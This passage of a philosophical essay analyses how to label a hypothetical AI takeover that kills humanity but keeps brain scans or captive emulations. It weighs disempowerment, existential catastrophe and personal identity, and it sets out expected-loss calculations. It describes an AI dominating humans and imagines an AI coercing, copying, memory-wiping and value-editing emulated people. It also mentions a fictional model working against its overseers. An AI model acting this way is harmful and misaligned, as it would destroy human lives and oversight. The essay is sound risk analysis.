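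For the third condition, Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that someone else has illegitimate power over you, whether or not they use it. Incapacitation means that you can't build a decent life, for example because you can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the course of civilization. One kind can occur without another. For example, people in a pleasant simulation might have friends and interesting work while an AI dominated them completely.

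### Nesov's baseline and the cheapest way to keep humanity

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks humanity will probably survive but be permanently disempowered. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence could keep humanity in comfort with a tiny share of its resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare might be enough for it to do so. He compares this to how we would probably treat a civilization of intelligent octopuses if we could preserve it safely and with few resources. Humanity would lose nearly everything else, including most of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. In the comments, he guesses at a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of those resources, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that badly warps what people would have wanted. He assigns most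 of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment.

Nesov acknowledges that the argument depends on the AI caring at least a little. One commenter doubted that it would care enough, given how humans have treated other species and indigenous peoples. The commenter also pointed out that recipients of such charity don't choose its form, which might be storage space for a brain scan, as in *AI 2027*.

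Nesov's replies come close to that. He suggests that the option requiring the fewest resources might be to digitize everyone, then upload or physically rebuild them when it is more convenient. An AI has a reason to hurry, and therefore to do this, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. He estimates that one is lost for every few years of delay. An AI willing to use even fewer resources on humans could skip the scans and restart humanity later from genetic data, with AIs standing in for the first human society and internet archives supplying the culture. "This kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity", he writes.

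Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the later minds and developments that originate in modern human civilization, which need not include any biological humans. An archive can therefore be one stage in preserving humanity if something follows it, but nothing ever follows the sealed archive. Nesov's description might turn out to be right for the archive with a chance of revival, but only if the AI eventually runs the scans.

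Kulveit and colleagues' definition of disempowerment applies to people who are trying to live and can't affect much. If files on disks are only descriptions, neither archive contains such people in 2035. It seems best to say that nobody is disempowered while the files are idle, and that people become disempowered if the AI wakes them and keeps control. Otherwise "disempowerment" would cover a plan to kill everyone and start again from DNA.

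### The conditions applied to four cases

The table applies the conditions to the cases with people who are alive at least some of the time.

| Case | People now | Can the population last? | Have they lost control? | Could they regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. One hour per century | About 9,100 at a time if the AI staggers the sessions | While the AI keeps running them | Yes | Almost certainly not |
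| 4. A million under AI control | 1 million | While the AI keeps running them | Yes | Only if the AI allows it or outsiders help |
| 5. A million governing themselves | 1 million | Yes | No | They already have it |
| 6. Archive and captives | 10,000 | Only if the AI allows children | Yes | Only if the AI allows it or outsiders help |

Anyone awake in the hour-per-century case is clearly disempowered. If the AI staggered the sessions and let people talk, each person could pass a message to someone whose hour had just begun, and the message would reach everyone in the archive within a century. But the AI could read and change the message at every step, so this would be a poor way to organize an uprising.

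The people in cases 3 and 4 also couldn't count on their labor for bargaining power. Bales points out that an AI gains from controlling human workers only while it is capable enough to take control but still needs their help. A superintelligence is probably past that point, so a strike by a million emulations would do it little harm.

The million who govern themselves control their own affairs, but Nesov might still call them disempowered if the AI kept the rest of the reachable universe, because he measures power partly by how much of the universe humanity has. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call this relative disempowerment. It is a real loss, but very different from living on a computer that someone else can switch off.

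In the last case only the captives, who are already Extinct in the Wild, are disempowered.

### Powers over emulated people

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, use the story of Emma, an emulation, to illustrate many of the powers a captor has over emulated people but not living ones. A fictional company, OpenMind, builds her in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then trains her to be safe and useful. Unlike Ruth, Emma is a composite of many people, but an AI could treat Ruth in the same ways.

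Pausing is the simplest of these powers. The AI could stop Ruth mid-sentence, spend a year working out how to answer her, and restart her without her noticing.

OpenMind regularly erases the memory of Emma, an emulation, so that she can't form subversive plans, and it rolls her back to a productive state when she would otherwise need sleep. It finds that she does routine office work best when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a nice vacation. An emulation restored to the previous day can't learn from a failed escape, as a human prisoner could, or remember any mistreatment.

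Copying gives the captor even more power. OpenMind lets Emma split a problem into parts and give each to a copy that exists only until it reports an answer. An AI that wanted Ruth's cooperation could try a thousand threats on a thousand copies, then use the most effective one on the Ruth it meant to keep.

Editing is perhaps the most serious problem. OpenMind's system alters Emma's neural parameters to remove unwanted patterns of thought, partly by causing fear or anxiety whenever they arise, and she ends up with values that feel like her own. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that running on someone else's computer doesn't by itself take away a person's agency, any more than the laws of physics do. A computer that runs a program faithfully has to follow the program's decisions. But if someone rewrites a brain into something else, its decisions are no longer the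 original person's. Propaganda and drugs also change living people, though much less precisely.

The captor also controls how fast the emulations run. At one stage Emma goes through about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. At that rate, a single emulation would experience more than 570 years in one clock hour. The hour-per-century case is therefore only as mild as it is because we assumed the speed of a living brain. Slowing people down would also be useful to a captor, since years could pass outside while they discussed a petition.

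Finally, the AI can delete people, and it can undo the deletion if it has a backup. In a footnote, Bradley and Saad suggest that an emulation might lose more by being deleted than a human loses by dying, because the emulation might otherwise have lived indefinitely.

The captives in case 6 avoid most of this only while they stay in their bodies. The AI already knows how to scan a brain, so it could make emulations of them too.

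### What counts as mistreatment

Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own ends, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her without her consent. It also exploits her labor, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. If an emulation is a new person rather than the one scanned, the AI in the hour-per-century case may also have wronged people by creating them.

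In case 4, the million are confined and have no political voice, however kind the AI is. A large and beautiful virtual world wouldn't excuse the confinement because, as Bradley and Saad point out, imprisoning innocent people is wrong no matter how much freedom they have inside. Whether the AI also commits the other wrongs depends on what it does with the million.

The AI might say that the people it holds are happy or that they agreed. Bradley and Saad doubt that happiness is enough, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Their agreement isn't enough either if the AI engineered it, because nobody can consent in advance to the process that produces their consent. The AI might also claim that it has to protect itself from the people it holds. Bradley and Saad reject a similar claim from OpenMind,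 which made Emma knowing that she could be dangerous, and an AI that chose to start the scans is in the same position.

These judgments don't require certainty that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to assign at least a 50% probability to Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than 1% to her having interests comparable to an ordinary human's. They argue that a justification would be needed even at 1%, because so many lifetimes of experience are at stake.

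### Why running an archive can be worse

If nobody exists in an idle file, then nobody in the sealed archive is in pain, lonely or afraid. Once the AI runs the scans, the people in them could be all three. OpenMind puts Emma through betrayal and bereavement to test whether her values hold. If the AI used the hour-long sessions for similar tests, Ruth would wake once a century to learn that her son was dead, and would remember every earlier time.

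An hour of life per century is plausibly better than none if the hours are pleasant or even dull, and a rescuer might eventually give people more. But Bradley and Saad allow that OpenMind's best defense for deleting versions of Emma may be that it treats them so badly that continuing to exist would be worse than deletion. The same could be true of eight billion people, so we can't rank the hour-per-century case above the sealed archive without knowing what the AI does to the living people in it.

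### Objections to each label

Calling the sealed archive "disempowered humanity" suggests that the AI only took control, when it killed eight billion people. It is also misleading to call the million people under AI control "extinct", because they are awake and can still be hurt or helped.

Saying "the AI killed everyone and kept scans that might be run" gives a rescuer a reason to be careful with the disks without hiding the killing. Someone might still prefer "disempowered" for the archive, because "dead" could encourage a rescuer to wipe the disks, but this description already addresses that concern. Someone who believes the scanned people are dormant can say so, but should add that they had no choice and have had no life since they were scanned.

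In case 4, the species is extinct, but a million emulated people are alive in captivity, and a fair description would include both facts. "Extinct" is accurate in that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains, but a rescuer couldn't tell from that word whether anyone needs help. A year's delay could mean a year of suffering for a million people, or far more if the AI runs the emulations faster, whereas the same delay would harm nobody in the sealed archive as long as the disks last.

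### From captivity to self-government

Better treatment wouldn't turn case 4 into case 5. Domination depends on what the AI can do, so a million people would still be under its power even if they were content and it never harmed them. Nesov expects a superintelligence to make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying people direct access to the physical world. If so, they could live very well and still be in case 4.

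To govern themselves, the million would need to control their hardware, their files and how they run. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov says that a good future without disempowerment would leave people free to think faster, save their own mental states and run several instances of themselves. In case 4, the AI holds all of those controls.

The transfer would also have to be secure, because if the AI could take the data center back at any time, the million would keep it only as long as the AI allowed. But they might not need to be strong enough to defeat the AI. Bales mentions that a group of AI systems could set up institutions that limit what any of them can do to humans. Citizens with a reliable constitution are in a similar position, since they govern themselves even though the army could overpower them.

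Even a secure transfer of control could be worthless if the AI had already edited the million people to want whatever it wants. They could take over every machine and change nothing. If the AI hadn't altered the original scans too, people could use them to compare their present values with the ones they had in 2030.

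## Testing whether humanity has lost its future

Knowing who is alive and who is in charge after a takeover isn't enough to tell whether it was an existential catastrophe. A million emulated people who govern themselves may still have lost most of what humanity could have had, if the AI keeps every other star within reach. An archive with nobody alive in it might lead to a great civilization a thousand years later. Philosophers have defined existential catastrophe by humanity's potential, meaning the good futures still open to it, and by the value of its future. The sealed archive is a catastrophe under all their definitions, but whether an archive with a chance of revival is one can depend on the definition.

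### Definitions in terms of potential

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed a badly programmed superintelligence under two categories of such risk. It could wipe out humankind, which would be a "bang", his word for a sudden extinction. It could also take over and pursue faulty goals, leading to a "shriek", in which some advanced civilization arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.

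Later writers usually quote the version of the definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which covers two kinds of threat. Intelligent life that began on Earth might die out too early, or it might survive but suffer "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. Bostrom counts life as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and a cumulative culture. Consensus-1, the AI that kills everyone in the race ending of *AI 2027*, comes from Earth and can do all of these, so the race ending isn't an extinction by this definition, with or without the archive.

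A future with an archive of scanned minds could still be what Bostrom calls a flawed realization, a catastrophe in which a civilization nearly reaches the highest possible level of technology but is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that it can achieve only a small part of the value it might have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix it. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilization of machines without experiences, where there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth. Scans that are never run can't make such a civilization less dismal, but they might make the flaw easier to remedy.

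In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He thinks of this as being locked into a bad set of futures. We might be locked into a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

The million people under AI control could be in a dystopia of this kind. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Ord calls a dystopia undesired if none of the actors living under it want it, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. If the million hate their captivity, the dystopia is enforced if we count the AI among the actors and undesired if we don't. If the AI edited them until they loved captivity, the dystopia would be desired and probably harder to leave.

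Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes cases where the destruction of humanity's potential is nearly complete but "some remote chance of recovery" is left, as Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* explains. He keeps the threshold vague, and he deliberately doesn't specify how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

Greaves considers three definitions of "potential", which have very different implications for an archive. One is the best future that is still possible. By that definition, an archive with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a splendid civilization would preserve humanity's potential in full. But so would having no archive, because a quantum fluctuation could in theory restore an extinct humanity. Greaves also gives a less fanciful counterexample, a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until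 humans die out but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. This seems clearly to be an existential catastrophe, even though the best future remains possible. An archive with a chance of revival is similar, except that the scanned minds can't plot their own escape as people under a dictatorship can.

Alternatively, potential might mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. This definition hardly helps with an archive, because files can't act well or badly. Greaves rejects it for another reason: many catastrophes worry us because we expect people to act badly. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. If she is right, we may as well define existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value.

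### Definitions in terms of value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already proposed such a definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Denying that it is one would be odd, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss turns out not to have been permanent. They avoid the problem by counting any event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value", whether or not humanity later recovers.

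Humanity can therefore suffer several existential catastrophes in a row. If the regime takes over and later the last hope of escape disappears, both events are existential catastrophes, because each destroys most of the expected value that was left. If an AI kills everyone but might revive the archive, erasing the archive would be a further existential catastrophe, but erasing the sealed archive would not be, since by stipulation it would never have been used.

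Greaves gives both an ex post definition, which depends on what actually followed, and ex ante definitions, which depend on what people could have expected. Ex post, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". If the AI might revive the archive in 2500, nobody in 2035 could be sure whether its takeover met this definition. The definition may also be too broad. If helping someone across the road led, through accidents nobody could foresee, to a dictator taking over the world a century later, that help would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* to keep using Agent-4 is a more natural candidate, because the members had evidence that the model was working against them.

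Her basic ex ante definition simply replaces "value" with "expected value". She then makes it exact. Let E[V] be the expected value of the world before some event C, and let X be the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The part in brackets is what extinction would destroy, which Greaves treats as the value of humanity's future. The number α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

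"Given C" can mean either what we should expect once we learn that C has happened, or what C would itself bring about. The difference matters when an event is evidence of a disaster but not its cause. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control by the end of 2027, but most are delighted with their lives until 2030. Suppose a journalist had uncovered the truth in 2029. On the first meaning, the discovery would have been an existential catastrophe, because anyone who heard of it should have expected a terrible future. Greaves discusses a similar case, a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, and prefers the causal meaning, which she calls counterfactual imaging. On that meaning, the journalist only revealed a catastrophe that had already happened.

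The killing in 2030 may not be the main catastrophe either. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe an inescapable regime that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They argue that the regime's takeover did the worst of the damage. If humanity had no real chance of recovering control after 2027, it lost most of its future before the robots scanned anybody.

### Calculating the loss

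Two numbers are enough to apply the expected-value definition to an archive. Let r be the probability that someone revives the archived people and a flourishing civilization results. Let v be the share of the original future's expected value that would then be open to them. With probability r the future is worth v, and otherwise it is worth nothing, so a fraction r·v of the expected value survives the takeover. The expected loss is

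1 − r·v

This formula assumes that whatever the AI does for itself has no value and that nobody suffers in the meantime. A world with neither people nor an archive counts as zero.

Bensinger is pessimistic about r. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that the AI won't store human brain states long-term. If it does store them to trade later, he gives less than a 1% chance that it meets aliens who want to trade and that a flourishing human civilization results. So if we know the AI has kept an archive for trade, the expected loss is more than 99%, even if v is 1. If we don't yet know whether it will keep one, r is below roughly 0.5% and the loss is above 99.5%. Bensinger's figure covers only revival through trade with aliens, so anyone who expects an AI to revive people for its own reasons should use a higher r.

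Suppose, much more optimistically, that r is 0.3 and v is 0.5. Then the expected loss is 1 − 0.15, or 85%, which is well over Greaves's 50% threshold but just under her 90% one, so the label depends on which threshold we choose. The archive has reduced the loss, but a takeover that deprives humanity of 85% of its future is a disaster whichever threshold we use.

| Assumptions | r | v | Expected loss | Over 50%? | Over 90%? |
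|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed archive | 0 | Any | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Archive kept for trade, with Bensinger's upper limit | 0.01 | 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Hopeful example | 0.3 | 0.5 | 85% | Yes | No |
| AI very likely to hand most of the future back | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% | No | No |

If the AI would revive people only to mistreat them, v is negative. With r at 0.3 and v at −0.5, the loss is 115%, so scanning nobody would have been better.

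### How much of the future would be left

v may matter more than r. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, if a billion people lived here at a time for another billion years. If emulations ran on computers throughout the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, an AI that was certain to revive everyone, but gave them only the Earth and kept the rest, would leave humanity with about one part in 10³⁶ of the value of the larger future, a loss of practically 100%.

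Many people will find that absurd, because a happy Earth seems worth a great deal more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Intuitively, such a world already has a significant fraction of all the value a future could have. If value has an upper limit and such a world comes close to it, v could be near 1 for people who got back only the solar system.

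According to the paper, however, this view is hard to defend. If value has an upper limit, how much good an action does can depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which seems irrelevant. A limit on badness is also implausible, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. So two people who agreed on exactly what the AI would do could still disagree about whether humanity had lost nearly everything or very little.

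Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects to the word "existential" on similar grounds. A civilization that lived happily on Earth until the sun died would count as having suffered an existential catastrophe, even though its existence was never in danger and its people might never have noticed anything wrong. Arepo would prefer to discuss how long civilization lasts separately from how good life in it is.

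A long wait before revival does little harm by itself. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", because it would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources that a civilization could eventually obtain. Nesov estimates that one of roughly four billion reachable galaxies becomes unreachable every few years. At that rate, a million years of waiting would put about 0.01% of them out of reach. The AI's actions during the wait are a bigger worry. Its machines are already spreading through the solar system in 2035, and v falls as the AI uses up resources that revived people would need.

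### Revival as a eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite of an existential catastrophe, which they call an existential eucatastrophe. It is an event that results in "much more expected value after the event than before", as the origin of life probably did. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

In the hopeful example, 15% of the original expected value remains after the takeover. If the AI then revives everyone and a flourishing civilization results, the figure rises to 50%. For an event to be a eucatastrophe, Greaves requires it to increase expected value by an amount at least comparable to the expected value just before it. A rise of 35 percentage points from 15% easily meets that condition. If revival had been 90% likely all along, it would raise the figure only from 45% to 50%. This would still be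 welcome, but it wouldn't be a eucatastrophe, because people would already have expected most of the value.

A happy ending wouldn't show that the takeover was harmless. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still put the passengers in danger. Likewise, if the expected loss in 2030 was 85%, preventing the takeover was worth enormous effort, whatever the AI did in 2500. Greaves suggests describing the unlikely overthrow of the dictatorship in her example as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe, and the same description fits a takeover followed by a revival. This avoids implying that the revival repaired everything. In the takeover example, half the original future would still be gone, and anyone the robots failed to scan would still be dead.

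### Why personal identity hardly matters here

Neither r nor v depends on whether an emulation of Ruth is Ruth. If the woman who wakes up in 2040 is a new person with Ruth's memories, and her life goes just as well as Ruth's would have, the future is just as good. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the value of a life of a given length and quality doesn't depend on whether the person already exists.

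Brain scans therefore have no special status. The memory bank in the race ending also holds genomes, from which the AI could restart humanity with new people. If that worked as well as reviving the scanned people, the AI could delete every scan without changing the expected loss. The scans reduce the loss only if they make humanity's revival more likely or the resulting civilization better. For example, revived people might already know how to run a hospital or raise a child, while the first generation grown from genomes would have only machines to teach them.

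The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, suggests another reason to prefer the scans. Adams regards humanity's future as a vast project made up of many overlapping projects, such as the search for knowledge, artistic traditions and our hopes for our grandchildren. He thinks continuity with the past is an important part of it. People revived from scans would remember what they and their societies had been trying to do, so they could take up the work again even if, strictly speaking, they were new people.

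Personal identity matters more if a good future has to include the people alive today. Bostrom considered this requirement in 2002, since many of us very much want not to die. If we accept it, even a smooth path to an excellent civilization eighty years from now would involve an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then unless cryonics had preserved them. He left open whether we should accept it. Anyone who does would have to decide whether Ruth survived before estimating v. On the biological view, revival could never make up for the loss of eight billion people, but on a generous psychological view the archive might prevent most of that loss.

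### Partial losses

An outcome that keeps 15% of the future's value doesn't fit well into a scheme with only two categories. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups misaligned takeover with extinction as a source of roughly zero-value futures, then asks how to improve the futures in which we survive. "Roughly zero" is right for the sealed archive but too crude for an archive that the AI has a real chance of reviving.

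*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if almost every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless. But the paper points out that different groups might divide up the resources of space, in which case the future could have anything from almost none to almost all of its possible value. If an AI gave revived humans a third of the galaxies and used the others for nothing worthwhile, the future's value would fall between those extremes.

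The paper illustrates the weakness of maxipok with the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok implies that this government should be created, although the expected loss is about five times the expected gain.

To compare actions, the paper divides an action's benefit into the part that comes from changing the probability of an existential catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is without one. Making an archive more useful after a takeover would change neither, as long as we still called the takeover a catastrophe, but it could still matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, and something we do now would preserve 15% of the future's value in that event instead of none. The expected gain is 3% of the value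 of a future without a takeover, the same as if we had cut the chance of a takeover from 20% to 17%. It is far from clear that anything we do now could have such an effect, but the example shows that we can miss part of an action's value if we treat all catastrophes as equally bad.

Convergence Analysis would reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and call a smaller lasting loss a "non-existential trajectory change". This usage is sensible, though people could still argue about whether 85% is a vast majority. Giving the estimated loss along with the label avoids most of that argument.

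### The six cases

The table shows what remains of humanity's future in each case, assuming as before that the AI's own activities have no value.

| Case | What remains | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed archive | Nothing | Yes |
| 2. Archive with a chance of revival | A fraction r·v | Yes at the 50% threshold, unless r·v is at least one half |
| 3. One hour per century | About 9,100 people running on average | Yes |
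| 4. A million under AI control | A million captive lives and any chance of release | Yes, unless a good release is likely |
| 5. A million governing themselves | Whatever they can build with the resources they hold | Depends on those resources |
| 6. Archive and captives | Ten thousand captive lives and any chance of release | Yes, unless a good release is likely |

If the million under AI control never grow in number, then in a billion years they will live about a thousandth as many lives as Bostrom estimates for the Earth alone, and a far smaller fraction of his larger figure. The million who govern themselves may have no more than that at first, but they can multiply, and thirteen doublings would bring them to more than eight billion. If they can also acquire new resources, they could have a future as large as the one humanity lost, and this case might not be an existential catastrophe.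 If the AI permanently confines them to a single data center, their situation is much closer to captivity than their freedom suggests.

The case of the ten thousand captives shows how counting survivors can mislead. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and total destruction would cut off nearly all of human history. By numbers alone, the captives' case is like the smaller war, since some people survive, but they can't rebuild anything unless the AI lets them. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares such people to giant pandas, and counts a near-worthless future as an existential catastrophe even if an AI chooses to conserve *Homo sapiens*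 in it.

### A flourishing AI civilization

So far we have assumed that the AI's own civilization is worthless, which may be wrong. Whether it could count as humanity's future depends on whose definition we use. Bostrom requires only intelligence, while Greaves also requires sentience. Ord's note on the word "humanity", which a commenter quotes under Arepo's essay, extends it to any "new kinds of moral agents" that we create. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons. An AI that killed eight billion people to make room for solar panels has given little evidence that it responds to moral reasons, though it might come to do so later.

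We can add the value of the AI's civilization to the formula. If that civilization will be worth half of the original future whether or not it revives anyone, the expected loss in the hopeful example is 1 − 0.5 − 0.15, or 35%. This is below both of Greaves's thresholds, so by either threshold an AI could kill everyone on Earth without causing an existential catastrophe.

That sounds monstrous, and some readers will take it as a reason to reject definitions based on value. I think it is better to remember how little the term covers.

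### Prospects that depend on the AI

We ordinarily say people have potential when there is something they could do. In 2035 the archived people can't do anything, and the AI holds all the resources they would need, so it is hard to say whose potential we mean. Bostrom recommends keeping our options open because we may be confused about what is valuable. He thinks we should preserve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn. An archive keeps open the option of having people again, but only the AI can exercise it.

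The expected-value definitions deal with this by including the AI's intentions in r. Humanity's prospects then change whenever the AI changes its plans, even if the archive stays the same. It seemed wrong for a change of plan to determine whether someone was already dead in 2035. It is less strange for a change of plan to affect humanity's prospects, because prospects often depend on other people's decisions. An heir's prospects get worse when a rich aunt cuts them out of her will, even if the heir never hears about it.

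Arepo argues that there is no sharp line between losses humanity can recover from and those it can't, because recovery is always more or less probable. The same is true of the archive. We could call it "recoverable" whether r were 0.3 or one in a million, so the word means little until someone estimates r.

### The problem of measuring loss against extinction

Greaves measures loss against the immediate extinction of humanity, which is a problem if we aren't sure whether a humanity that exists only in an archive is extinct. If we count it as extinct, the zero point is "everyone dead, with a hopeful archive left over". The takeover then destroys as much as extinction would, so the loss is 100%. If extinction means that the archive is gone as well, the loss is 85%, even though the AI and the files are the same in both calculations.

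We can avoid the circularity by describing the zero point without the word "extinction". For example, it could be a world in which no person, emulation or other sentient successor to humanity ever lives again. We then value the archive by the chance it offers of a better outcome, and we can calculate the loss before deciding whether anyone in the files counts as alive.

People who don't think extinction would be very bad face a different difficulty. Greaves mentions the view that humans do so much harm to other animals that our early disappearance would be an improvement. On that view, the future that the takeover destroyed had negative value, so it makes no sense to say that humanity lost 85% of it. Greaves accepts that people who hold this view would need another benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

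## Combining the answers into one classification

Different tests give different answers for most of the six cases. The middle columns of the table below count people who lived before the attack and are still alive. That count depends on whether survival requires the same organism or only a continuing psychology. If Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters in survival, we should instead count the people for whom what does matter continues, even if nobody is strictly identical to them. We assume that a scan is a suitable cause of psychological continuity, that a file no computer is running is not a person, and that the AI's own activities have no value.

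| Case | Is the species extinct? | Survivors, biological view | Survivors, psychological view | People for whom what matters continues | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed archive | Yes | None | None | None | Yes |
| 2. Archive with a chance of revival | Yes | None | None yet | None yet | Yes, unless a good revival is likely |
| 3. One hour per century | Yes | None | 8 billion, for an hour per century | 8 billion, for an hour per century | Yes |
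| 4. A million under AI control | Yes | None | 1 million | 1 million | Yes, unless a good release is likely |
| 5. A million governing themselves | Yes | None | 1 million | 1 million | Depends on their resources |
| 6. Archive and captives | No | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, unless a good release is likely |

The psychological column matches the one beside it because the AI runs only one copy of each person. If it ran a second copy of everyone in case 4, a rule against branching would reduce the psychological count to zero, while the other count would stay at a million. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) allows for this result because it treats identity and survival as separate questions, so someone could lose their identity in an upload and still survive.

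Nobody needs to argue about the sealed archive, which gets the worst answer in every column. The trouble starts when emulations are running.

### An extinct species with living members

On the psychological view, the million who govern themselves once belonged to *Homo sapiens* and have outlived it. If people aren't essentially organisms, they can outlive their species much as most citizens of Yugoslavia outlived their country and became citizens of others.

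A species can also end by gradually turning into a new one, which the philosopher Émile Torres calls "phyletic" extinction in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*. Nobody has to die early, and transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond our present biology, may even look forward to it.

The million reached a similar result through a massacre, and they are only one in 8,000 of the people alive before it. The rest are dead or, at best, files that nobody runs. "The species is extinct but its members survived" is therefore a misleading summary of case 5, even for someone sure of the psychological view. That summary is literally true of the hour-per-century case, where all eight billion survive, though on average only about 9,100 of them are awake at a time.

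### New people who carry on human culture

Someone who holds the biological view would instead say of case 5 that everyone from before the attack is dead, and that a million new people remember human lives, speak human languages and can finish the novels and proofs the dead left behind. No observation could show which description is right, because both fit the same computers running the same software.

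This outcome doesn't depend on the biological view. If the AI built its million by merging the scans of many people, as OpenMind built Emma, hardly anyone would say that a particular dead person had survived, but human culture might still be well looked after.

Whether humanity would have survived is harder to say. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's example of humans who continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch with no idea that the last one existed. Frick thinks that the species survives in this example but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The million are the opposite case, because they still have their knowledge of the past although the species is gone.

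Finneron-Burns would say humanity has ended in case 5, because she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends if uploads replace us, even if they can do everything we do. Bostrom and Ord would accept suitable successors as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why bodies matter, and she takes a possible answer from the philosopher Bernard Williams: it matters to us that our own kind produces art and science, because we feel kinship with it, even if it makes no difference to the universe which beings produce them.

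This is a good reason not to treat the existence of a brilliant AI as consolation for our own disappearance. It is a weaker reason in the case of emulations, because many people would feel closer to an emulation of their sister than to a human stranger.

Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would be over if every human led a wretched life. By her definition, if the AI treats the ten thousand captives badly enough, humanity has ended although the species hasn't. Humanity would presumably begin again if the AI fed them better and let them have children. It seems clearer to say that the captives are alive and badly off.

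In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Extinction is terminal if our species disappears forever, and final if it also leaves no successors. It is normative if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, so a misaligned AI that killed everyone would cause terminal extinction but not final extinction.

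An archive doesn't affect whether extinction is final, because the AI is a successor with or without it. But if the AI used the archive to rebuild human beings, and they belonged to the old species, the extinction would turn out not to have been terminal. Running the scans would produce conscious successors, which might be enough to avoid normative extinction.

### Doubt about identity

Few people are certain which theory of identity is right, and it is tempting to deal with the doubt by averaging. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in the psychological view, meaning that you think it as likely to be true as false, and you give the rest to the biological view. Suppose also that there is a 0.1 chance that the AI will revive all eight billion scanned people, with one copy of each. The expected number of survivors is

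0.5 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 400 million

There is a 5% chance that the psychological view is true and the AI revives everyone, in which case there are eight billion survivors. Otherwise there are none, so there is a 95% chance that nobody survived. The expected number of survivors is 400 million, which is not a possible outcome, though it sounds like a dreadful disaster that a fairly large population lived through.

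The gap arises because a theory of identity is true of everyone or of no one. A disease that kills 95% of the people it infects leaves some alive, but the psychological view can't be true of Ruth and false of her neighbor. The AI's decision is also all-or-nothing in this example. The table compares three situations with the same expected number of survivors.

| Situation | Expected survivors | Chance that nobody survived |
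|---|---|---|
| 0.1 chance that the AI revives everyone, credence 0.5 that revival is survival | 400 million | 95% |
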